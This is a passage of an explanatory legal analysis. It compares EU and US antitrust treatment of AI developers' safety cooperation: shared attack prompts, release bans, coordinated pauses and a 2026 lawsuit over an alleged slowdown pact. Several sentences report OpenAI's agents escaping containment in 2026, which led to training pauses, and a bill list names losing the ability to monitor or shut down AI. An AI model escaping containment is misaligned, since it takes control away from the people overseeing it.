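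Companies can also use cooperation on safety to avoid making progress. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog-control equipment. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment, but the government alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing it, and had agreed on when to install it. The companies settled that autumn through a consent decree, a court order that the parties accept without a finding of guilt. It barred such agreements and required the companies to license patents without royalties. The government never had to prove its allegations, but they closely resemble what the European Commission found in the AdBlue case half a century later.

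### American and European law compared

| | Article 101(3) | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of benefit allowed | Objective economic or technical gains, including some environmental and social ones | Benefits to competition, such as lower costs, better products or easier comparison |
| Who must receive it | Consumers in the affected market as a group, including their share of collective benefits | Generally customers in the affected market |
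| Burden of proof | The accuser proves the restriction, then the companies prove all four conditions | The plaintiff proves harm, the companies prove a justification, and the plaintiff proves a less restrictive alternative |
| Limits on output | Often restrictions by object, but the companies may still try to justify them | Usually illegal per se, with no justification allowed |
| Private damages | The actual loss, plus interest | Three times the loss, plus lawyers' fees |

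EU law accepts more kinds of benefit, but American law requires companies to prove less when the rule of reason applies. If it is unclear whether a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well, the companies lose in Europe but win in the United States.

American developers also have more potential opponents. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. Felstead points out that a federal decision not to act does not bind the states. Private plaintiffs can collect all of the trebled damages from any one member of a conspiracy, and federal law gives that member no right to make the others pay their share.

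### The four developers in an American court

If the four developers had the same 70% share in the United States, a court would very probably judge part (a), the shared prompts and filter, under the rule of reason. A plaintiff would have to prove that the sharing harmed competition, and a large market share alone does not prove that. Even if the plaintiff proved harm, the developers could show that each company's filter now stops attacks that only the others had seen.

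The promise to keep the prompts secret should also be lawful. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court traced the rule of reason back to an English judgment of 1711 about a man who sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was limited in time and place, and it made the bakery easier to sell. The secrecy promise similarly makes developers willing to share.

A court might hold part (b), the release ban, unlawful without considering any evidence about safety. A plaintiff would call the ban an agreement to limit output. The developers would call it a quality standard with an independent test, and would say judges have no experience with such agreements in AI. The plaintiff probably has the better argument because the ban directly stops sales.

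If a court did apply the rule of reason, the earlier figures, now in dollars, would lead to a different result than in Europe. Subscribers prove that the ban costs them $120 million a year in higher prices. The developers answer that chatbots now make fewer dangerous mistakes, which is worth $90 million to the same subscribers. They also want to count the $200 million gain to the public, but a judge would probably exclude it.

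The subscribers would then propose publishing the test results instead of banning releases. In the earlier example, publication achieved seven eighths of the ban's benefit. An American court would require the subscribers to prove that publication delivers the same benefit as the ban, so the developers might win at this step.

They would still lose if the court then balanced $90 million against $120 million. With the same figures, they could win in the EU if users made up 40% of the public, but in the United States they might owe $360 million for each year of the agreement.

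But the developers would win at the first step if the subscribers' economists could not show that the ban had raised prices or otherwise harmed competition. A European authority could avoid having to prove such effects by treating the ban as a restriction by object.

The developers could improve their legal position by replacing the ban with a certification mark. Each member could release any model, but only a model that passed the test could carry the mark. Hospitals and banks could then insist on the mark, which would give developers a reason to compete for it. This fits American law well because customers make the choice. It protects the public much less than a ban would, since somebody who wants help with malware would choose a model without the mark.

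## Agreements to slow down or pause AI development

A release ban stops a model that has failed a test. A pause can also stop companies whose models have passed every test, and it can stop them from building models as well as selling them. This is the hardest case for competition law because the restriction is itself the safety measure. If companies agree to share a filter, lawyers can remove a term that limits competition and the filter will still work. An agreement to slow development reduces risk only by slowing down the companies that sign it, so shortening the slowdown also reduces the time it provides for safety research.

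### What the proposals ask developers to do

Felstead considers the most developed proposal to be the one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
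4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once it meets safety thresholds that the scheme has defined.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause. In the first, each developer faces public pressure and decides for itself whether to pause. In the second, the developers sign an agreement with each other. In the third, they all sign up with the same auditor, which tests their models and tells them when to pause. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

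The third step matters most for competition law, since developer B stops work because developer A's model failed. This can make sense for safety, because if one company's model has learned to break into computer networks, a rival's model of the same size may be about to learn it too. But it also means one company's bad result holds back its competitors' products.

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". It thought that a pause by one company would only change which company leads. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have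 to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic's offer is the kind of announcement the European Commission warns against, because it makes a strategic step depend on what competitors do. The risk is small at first but grows once a competitor responds.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. The essay does not ask for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan:

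1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

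The second step raises most of the antitrust questions. According to Holland & Knight, developers might agree on checkpoints, where a model with a certain dangerous ability must meet specific alignment requirements before its developer trains it further or sells it. They might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support, and mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote.

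Competitors replied within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man had fully endorsed the plan. President Trump rejected the idea and called the fear of AI a hoax.

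### How rivals could check a pause

The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that anyone could verify the more ambitious parts of Amodei's plan. Amodei compared a "speed limit" on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from the air as one answering customers' questions.

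Developers could limit computing power instead, but computing power is a poor measure of progress. Amodei concedes in his essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express. A company that found a better training method could build a stronger model with the same number of chips, and its competitors could not detect the improvement by counting chips.

Embedded evaluators can observe training from inside a company, and they reduce the legal risk of checking compliance. If developers checked on each other directly, they would have to exchange compute plans and training schedules, some of the most legally risky information for competitors to share. An evaluator can instead report to the other developers only whether the company has kept its promise.

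### Irish beef and Portuguese minivans

Article 101(1) lists agreements that limit technical development among its examples of prohibited conduct, so an agreement to slow or pause AI development starts at a disadvantage in the EU. The closest precedent concerns the Irish beef industry, which had more processing plants than it needed. After a government task force recommended cutting back, the ten main processors formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in 2002 to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity.

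The companies that stayed in business would pay the others to leave, funding the payments through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each one above it. The companies that left would close their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete with the remaining companies for two years.

The Court of Justice held in *BIDS* (C-209/07, 2008) that a plan to cut capacity among Irish beef processors was a restriction by object. The Court noted that the plan paid competitors to leave the market and that a higher levy discouraged the remaining companies from growing. Even if the processors' sole aim was to end a crisis in their industry, they could raise it only under Article 101(3).

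A general pause has the same basic structure, since competitors agree on how much each of them will hold back. The developers could argue that their pause differs because it would be temporary, nobody would be paid to leave, and it would be meant to protect the public rather than their own profits. They could also cite a 2014 case about French bank cards, in which the Court said that judges should interpret the object category narrowly and consider an agreement's economic context. These arguments might work for a short pause after a model has shown a specific dangerous ability. They are much weaker for an agreement to improve all models more slowly, because its purpose is to reduce innovation, whatever the reason.

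The case went back to the Irish courts, but the processors dropped their claim in 2011, so the courts never settled whether their plan met Article 101(3).

Developers can still try to justify an agreement to slow down or pause under Article 101(3), because no kind of agreement is excluded from it in advance. In *Matra Hachette* (T-17/93, 1994), the EU's lower court considered a joint factory that Ford and Volkswagen had set up in Portugal to build a minivan. Matra, which made the competing Renault Espace, challenged the Commission's decision to exempt the project. The court rejected the challenge and held that, in principle, even an agreement that is very harmful to competition can be exempted if it meets all the conditions.

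In the Ford and Volkswagen minivan case, the Commission also mentioned that the factory would bring jobs and investment to a poor region. The court accepted this partly because the decision did not depend on it. Ford and Volkswagen were offering buyers a new car, whereas developers who pause would have no new product and would rely mainly on the kind of public benefits that the Commission treated as an extra.

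### A pause under the four conditions

A pause does not improve any product by itself, so the first condition already causes trouble. Some algebra shows where the benefit comes from. Let *h* be the yearly chance that the next generation of models causes a disaster. Over *H* years, the total risk is about *hH* if *h* is small. A pause delays those models by *T* years, and safety research during the pause lowers the yearly chance to *k*. The total risk is then *k*(*H* − *T*), so the pause reduces it by

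*hH* − *k*(*H* − *T*) = *hT* + (*h* − *k*)(*H* − *T*).

The first term, *hT*, is the benefit of the delay alone, and the second is the benefit of what researchers learn during it. With a six-month pause, a five-year period and research that halves the risk, the delay contributes 0.5*h* and the research 2.25*h*, or about four fifths of the total. The delay may contribute even less in practice, because chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and developers may catch up quickly afterwards.

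In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei argues that pacing development to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. As with the release ban, the Commission would probably consider that benefit too indirect unless something obliged the developers to use the time that way. The agreement could require each developer to move a fixed share of its idle computing power to safety research and publish the results.

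An agreement to pause has its strongest case on the second condition, necessity. The race to the bottom discourages each developer from stopping alone, which is why Anthropic gave up its own binding promise to pause. EU law does not solve this problem either, because the AI Act largely excludes internal research models. Huijts adds that the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, is of limited use for internal models that are not part of a platform's service.

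But the developers must also justify each detail of the pause, such as why a company whose model passed the test must stop too, and why the pause lasts six months rather than three. An evaluation-based scheme is easier to justify than a general slowdown because it has a defined trigger, covers only similar models, and ends when the developers have fixed the problem.

A pause costs consumers more than the release ban does. Suppose a new model is worth €2 a month more than the old one to each of 50 million subscribers. A six-month pause then costs them €600 million, even if nobody raises prices. If the pause also delays every later model by six months, and a new generation with a similar improvement arrives each year, subscribers lose another €600 million every year until the developers catch up.

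The earlier figures put subscribers at 11% of the public and a statistical life at €3 million, so the subscribers' share of the loss from an attack that killed a million people in the EU would be about €330 billion. To make up for €600 million, the pause would have to reduce the chance of the attack by about 180 in 100,000, which is 20 times the break-even point for the release ban. Some AI researchers think that advanced models carry far greater risks than this, while others find such numbers absurd. An authority that insists on verifiable gains would have trouble accepting either view.

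The last condition, that some competition must remain, is the hardest for a pause to meet. Under Anthropic's own requirements, a pause works only if all the developers near the frontier take part, since otherwise the least careful ones catch up. But then nobody is left to compete in developing the next generation of models. The developers could collect better evidence on the other three conditions, but no evidence will resolve this conflict.

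Developers could reduce the legal risk by narrowing the pause. If they stopped training models to carry out cyberattacks but continued everything else, they would still compete to build the best assistant for doctors or programmers, and a court might accept that enough competition remains. But abilities often develop together. A model that gets better at writing software usually also gets better at finding weaknesses in software, so a narrow pause may not cover the training that creates the danger. Amodei's proposal to limit the general rate of progress avoids this gap but is much harder to defend legally.

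In September 2026, Huijts also saw a possible breach of Article 101, particularly if coordinating the pace of development restricts innovation or puts new entrants at a disadvantage. Huijts is less concerned about talks on common safety standards, which would not require companies to agree on a pace.

### Promising to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further than a pause. Under its Assist Clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to human-level general AI and help it instead. The typical trigger in the charter is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Hua and Belfield accept that the clause could effectively shut a company down.

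The clause carries little risk while it is only in OpenAI's own charter, because nobody else has agreed to it. But the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", and Article 101 would apply to those. OpenAI could claim a more direct gain than companies that only pause, since it would be combining its researchers and computers with another company's. It would have more trouble showing why it must also stop competing, because it could share its safety research and still sell its own models.

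The agreement would also remove one of the few strong competitors just as another was about to take a decisive lead, so it is difficult to see how it could leave enough competition to satisfy Article 101(3). If OpenAI handed over its staff and technology permanently, the deal might count as a merger instead. The companies would then usually need approval before completing it, so they would at least know in advance whether it was lawful.

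American law would be at least as strict. In 1980, two companies that taught Georgia bar exam courses agreed that one would leave the state in return for a share of the other's revenue. The price of the course soon rose from $150 to more than $400. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the agreement was illegal on its face. OpenAI would have a far better motive, but under the per se rule a court does not consider motives.

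### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

In most cartel cases, plaintiffs struggle to prove that the companies agreed on anything, since companies rarely put such agreements in writing. Felstead argued in June 2026 that an agreement to pause AI development would be easy to prove, because it only works if developers make firm commitments, have a duty to notify each other, can verify compliance, and face consequences for breaking the deal. These features prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

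The legal risk therefore rises as a pause becomes more reliable. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself, and a serious risk of per se condemnation if they formally commit to hold back products. Separate contracts with one auditor carry an intermediate risk. A failed test at one company can still stop another company's work, so the contracts function much like an agreement between competitors. Even if the developers escaped the per se rule, they would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept the danger of competition as a defense.

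Developers could reasonably argue that the per se rule does not cover every pause. The rule is for "naked" restraints, which have no purpose except to suppress competition, and a pause that forms part of a joint testing and research project has another purpose. American courts generally apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project, and developers could say that nobody can study a dangerous ability properly while competitors are rushing to reproduce it. This argument would be more credible if the trigger for a pause were independent of the companies, because they could not then choose to pause whenever sales were weak.

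The argument works better for Alaga and Schuett's scheme than for a general slowdown. If the developers would do the same research without the pause, the pause is not part of the project and a court could treat it as a naked restraint. Holland & Knight suggests a safer form, in which developers jointly invest in safety research while each decides its own development timetable. This is sensible legal advice, but it excludes an agreement to pause.

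### The lawsuit over the slowdown

The federal court in northern California hearing *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' September 2026 suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, may be the first to consider these arguments. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the subscribers rely only on Section 1 of the Sherman Act and want treble damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

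The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They note that Musk replied within about an hour, Altman committed OpenAI to the first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

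Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs' filing relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The Californian plaintiffs have some legal support for treating a public invitation this way. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew the plan required joint action and went along with it. But those distributors did impose the restrictions. The plaintiffs must show that the AI companies agreed to slow down, and the clearest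 commitment in the replies was to accept outside evaluators, which each company can do alone. OpenAI has also released new Astra models since then.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. The working group may therefore matter more than the public replies. The plaintiffs could have a strong case if its members discussed release dates or training schedules, but the meetings would be weak evidence of an agreement if they discussed only test methods.

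As Stan explains, the complaint also treats Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the coordination was risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. This is not very convincing. A company that asks for permission may well be waiting for the answer. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman called for consistent federal safety requirements and said that OpenAI could start providing "this confidence" without an exemption, but he did not say that OpenAI would start to limit its progress.

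The claim for damages has a different problem, which is proving a loss. The plaintiffs say they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition, whereas subscribers usually complain of a price increase. Levine reports that they concede the effect has not yet shown up in products, because development takes months. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $19, a subscriber would lose $12 a year, and treble damages would be $36. But the plaintiffs have no established loss to triple until someone can show what the models would have been like without the agreement. This problem affects the request for an injunction less, since a plaintiff can seek one against a threatened loss.

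The companies can also defend some of their conduct as lobbying, because antitrust law does not stop competitors from jointly asking the government for regulation. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to a private agreement that takes effect without government rules, not to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for such rules.

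The reported disputes so far are about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On November 16, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. The court had scheduled an initial conference for December 23.

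### Four ways to slow down

A pause can take several legal forms, and the forms that protect the companies best in court usually bind them least.

| Design | Legal risk in the EU | Legal risk in the United States | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public unilateral pledges | Low, unless a pledge depends on what competitors do | Low, though plaintiffs may present several pledges as one agreement | Small, since a company can withdraw its pledge |
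| Separate contracts with one auditor | Medium to high, depending on whether one failure stops everyone | Medium, with the choice of legal test uncertain | Moderate to large, if the auditor can see training |
| Direct pact | High; probably a restriction by object, with Article 101(3) as the only defence | Very high; probably illegal per se | Large if every frontier developer joins, and much smaller otherwise |
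| Statutory duty | Low, if the law leaves companies no choice | Low, if the law requires the pause | Large where the law applies, but slow to arrive |

Unilateral pledges have some effect. After its July slowdown, OpenAI paused training again in September when its agents escaped a second time, Fortune reported. But both pauses followed an accident, and a pledge made in advance is easier to break when a competitor is about to release something better.

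If the auditor can stop only the developer whose own model failed, the auditor contracts hardly connect the competitors, and each developer could have signed for its own reasons. If one failure stops everybody, each developer is accepting a limit because its competitors accept it too. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in *Eturas* (2016), where the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the arrangement unless they had publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. AI developers who sign identical contracts with the same auditor would know far more about each other's commitments than those agencies did.

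Each developer could also help show that it is acting independently by signing before it knows whether the others will, under a contract that stays in force if they refuse. A term that cancels the contract when a competitor leaves would make developers more willing to sign, but it would also be good evidence of a joint plan.

Felstead thinks a statutory duty is the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, but also the least likely to come soon. Amodei has also turned to legislation. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI laws and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them.

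The law would have to set the trigger and require the pause itself. If it only encouraged developers to agree on a pause, they would be in the same position as the Irish beef processors, who lost their case even though they had acted on a government task force's recommendation. An American statute would cover most frontier developers but could not make a Chinese one pause, so it would remove the antitrust problem but leave the race with China to diplomacy.

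## How companies can learn in advance whether a plan is lawful

The four developers would like to know whether their agreement is lawful before they sign it. The washing machine makers could find out by applying to the European Commission for an exemption. That system ended in May 2004, when EU law made companies responsible for judging their own agreements. Companies in Europe and the United States now have only guidelines, informal letters and a few statutes to go by, and most of these protect a company only from the authority that wrote them.

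### What uncertainty costs

Suppose a joint testing project is worth €5 million to a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion. Its lawyers estimate a 1% chance that an authority will condemn the project and impose the maximum fine of 10% of turnover, or €2 billion. The expected fine is €20 million, so the developer drops a project that is 99% likely to be lawful. If a letter from the authority cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected fine would fall to €2 million and the project would go ahead. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, so the example overstates the likely fine, but it leaves out legal fees and claims for damages. The developer also ignores the project's benefit to everyone else when it decides.

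Legal uncertainty usefully deters companies that would use safety as an excuse for a cartel. But it also leads lawyers to stop useful projects, and these are harder to count than the cartels an authority catches, because nobody keeps a record of them.

The best evidence that antitrust concerns discourage safety collaboration in AI comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, about distillation, or model copying. He said antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify it, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Forum to detect copying, so they seem to exchange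 warnings without planning a joint response.

Just Security adds that in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies, and that employees of leading developers often say so in private. Readers can't check these private remarks, and the article's writers have a stake in the question because they drafted a similar law and advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend. They also acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep the companies from collaborating.

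Joint tests give weaker evidence that fear of regulators limits collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 joint tests to released models, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason. That is possible, but developers have many other reasons to keep competitors away from unreleased models, such as protecting trade secrets.

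NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at a press briefing on September 15, 2026 that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. It is hard to believe that antitrust law paralyses the industry when its three leading companies are talking to each other. However, Lehane did not say what they had discussed, and his view does not bind a court. The Californian subscribers sued three days after the briefing.

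Legal uncertainty therefore probably matters least for exchanges of attack data, which already happen. It matters more when companies want to respond jointly to a threat or examine each other's unreleased models. It may affect smaller developers most, since they have fewer lawyers. Smaller developers and SpaceXAI are also outside the Forum.

### Asking the European Commission

In October 2022 the European Commission revised its Informal Guidance Notice, which explains when the Commission will answer a company's question in a published "guidance letter". The question must be new or unresolved, and the answer must be worth the Commission's time. The companies must have a fairly advanced plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. It will not comment on an issue already before the EU courts. It may also decline to answer. A letter does not bind national courts or authorities,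 and the Commission can change its view, but it normally will not fine a company that relied on the letter in good faith.

The Commission issued the first two letters under this notice in July 2025. One concerned port terminal operators that wanted to cooperate in buying electric equipment for moving containers, and the other, German companies including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen that wanted to negotiate patent licences together. The Commission was broadly content with both plans, subject to safeguards such as limits on the information the companies exchanged.

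Both groups were cooperating as buyers, so the letters give little guidance to competitors who agree on what to sell. But they show that the Commission will answer a well-prepared question about a project with a public benefit. A plan to test unreleased models through an independent laboratory would be a good subject for the next letter, because it is new, specific and important to the whole industry. The Commission could say who may see the results and in what form.

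A release ban would be new as well, but the Commission would have to decide whether it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3), and the developers do not yet have the evidence. A favourable letter could also become outdated quickly, because it applies to the facts the companies described, and shares in this market can shift by several points within months.

The Commission can move faster in an emergency. In April 2020 hospitals were running short of medicines for Covid-19 patients, and generic drug makers wanted to coordinate production through their trade association, Medicines for Europe. The Commission sent the association a "comfort letter" accepting temporary cooperation. Its conditions included opening the cooperation to any willing manufacturer, keeping minutes and exchanging only necessary information. The Commission withdrew its special Covid framework in 2022, but it could create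 another.

Developers could use a letter like this after an accident. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, for instance, the Commission could have told developers within days that they were free to compare how they contain models during tests. A pause is a harder case because the drug makers were cooperating to supply more medicine, while a pause would make developers supply less.

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 offers much stronger protection. It lets the Commission decide formally that Article 101 does not prohibit an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets all four conditions. National courts may not contradict such a decision, so it would also block most damages claims in the EU. The regulation's preamble mentions new types of agreement that earlier cases have not settled, and AI safety collaboration fits that description well.

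Yet the Commission has never used this power. Companies cannot apply for a decision, since the Commission must act on its own initiative and only where the Union's public interest requires it. If it ever uses the power for AI, it would more likely do so for an agreement on containing models during tests than for a pause, because it could more easily find that enough competition remains.

Companies can use the soft safe harbour for sustainability standards without asking anyone, but at best it would reassure them about a common test, not a release ban.

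### Britain's open door

Under its open-door policy, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority invites companies to discuss environmental agreements with it before they sign. It does not expect to fine companies that disclosed the relevant facts and followed its advice. It has published its advice to the Fairtrade Foundation and the conservation charity WWF so that other companies can learn from those cases.

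The policy covers only environmental sustainability, but in November 2023 the authority also said it would not prioritise investigations of drug makers that negotiated, under certain conditions, to make combinations of their medicines available to the National Health Service. It could issue a similar statement about AI companies sharing attack prompts or testing each other's models. Such a statement would not stop private claims or have any effect in the EU.

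### American guidelines and letters

From 2000, American companies could consult Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", where the agencies presumed a collaboration to be lawful. One covered companies that together held no more than 20% of each affected market, and another covered joint research that at least three other independent projects could replace.

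In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines, which they said relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead notes that the safety zones would probably not have helped frontier developers anyway. A more useful passage explained that if companies genuinely combined their work, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to any restriction reasonably necessary to that work, even one that would otherwise be illegal per se.

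In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told them that some American technology companies wanted guidance on collaborations involving AI. The research organisation RAND and several others also asked for such guidance. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the department was considering it. Antitrust experts were still asking for it in mid-November, so the agencies had apparently not issued it by then.

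The US antitrust agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity is a model for guidance on AI safety collaboration. Companies had been reluctant to warn each other about hackers because their lawyers worried about antitrust law. The agencies replied that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Mondaq, the statement concerned technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, which reveals little about a company's prices, output or strategy.

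A statement on AI could use the same reasoning for attack signatures, jailbreaks and most incident reports. That reasoning would apply less well to joint access to unreleased models, and hardly at all to a slowdown.

A developer with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it would probably sue, or that it declines to say. The Federal Trade Commission gives advisory opinions in much the same way. According to Just Security, these answers often take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous weakness.

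The agencies can answer quickly if they want to. In 2020 they promised to respond to pandemic-related requests within seven days. That July, the Justice Department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. Rivals usually have to keep such information from each other, so the decision is a useful precedent for AI companies, although the six drug companies were also trying to increase supply.

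Woodward has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". This weakens the companies' complaint, because a developer that fears antitrust law can describe its project and ask. But a meeting gives the developer nothing in writing to rely on, and asking can create legal risk. The department normally publishes business review requests, and plaintiffs could use one against the company, as the Californian subscribers have used Amodei's call for a waiver, especially if the company went ahead before it had an answer.

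Even a favourable letter would not have prevented the Californian lawsuit, because such letters do not bind private plaintiffs or the states. A court may still find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

### The statute for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection against private plaintiffs too. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to joint production and standard-setting bodies. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for a qualifying joint venture. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, they owe only actual damages if they lose. If a joint filter unlawfully cost customers $40 million, its makers would owe $40 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees, instead of $120 million plus fees. Companies that win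 can sometimes recover their own fees.

The Act has no limit on market share, unlike the EU's block exemption for research, so four developers with a combined 70% of the market could use it. It covers experiments, testing, building prototypes and exchanging research results. Felstead thinks jointly designed attack tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify.

The Act does not make a venture lawful, and it leaves out some of the most important safety measures. It does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a participant's products, so it does not cover the release ban. It also does not cover dividing up a market or exchanging information about prices and costs that the project does not need.

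The protection also applies only to making or performing a contract. Just Security considers this a serious obstacle, because a researcher who discovers a new jailbreak wants to call a colleague at another company right away, without first drafting a joint venture agreement. Developers could reduce the problem by signing a general research contract in advance and exchanging findings under it, but such a contract could not easily cover a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

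### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026 two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, introduced a bill that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt the exchange of information or assistance about six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security;
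- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

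The list leaves out most everyday chatbot failures, such as invented drug doses, encouragement of delusions and discrimination against job applicants. Companies must also act for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the activity may serve other aims. Collaboration on a filter that blocks both weapons recipes and bad medical advice might therefore lose the protection. The exemption for information does not permit price fixing, market sharing, boycotts or the exchange of price and cost data.

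The most radical clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI solely to reduce a listed risk. They would first have to send the head of the antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need his approval or have to wait for a reply. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so subscribers might not know why a new model was late.

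If sued, the companies would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Just Security concludes that abuse is highly unlikely.

These safeguards work much better against bad faith than against mistakes. Unlike Article 101(3), the bill does not require an agreement's benefits to justify its cost to consumers. Four developers acting in good faith could agree to a delay that cost subscribers $120 million a year and barely improved safety, and the Attorney General could not stop them on that ground alone. Congress might accept this to prevent a catastrophe, but a time limit and an independent review would reduce the harm from mistakes.

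The table shows who could still sue under each American option.

| Protection | Justice Department | States and private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement or guidelines | Unlikely to sue, but can change its policy | Free to sue |
| Favourable business review | Unlikely to sue over the conduct described | Free to sue |
| Notified research venture | Can sue under the rule of reason | Can sue under the rule of reason, for actual damages only |
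| Banks–Schiff bill, if enacted | Can seek an injunction if the defence fails or risks would rise | Lose if the companies prove the defence |

None of these options protects a company in Europe. The Banks–Schiff bill would permit developers to delay a model but would not require them to, so they could not rely on the EU's exception for conduct that the law requires.

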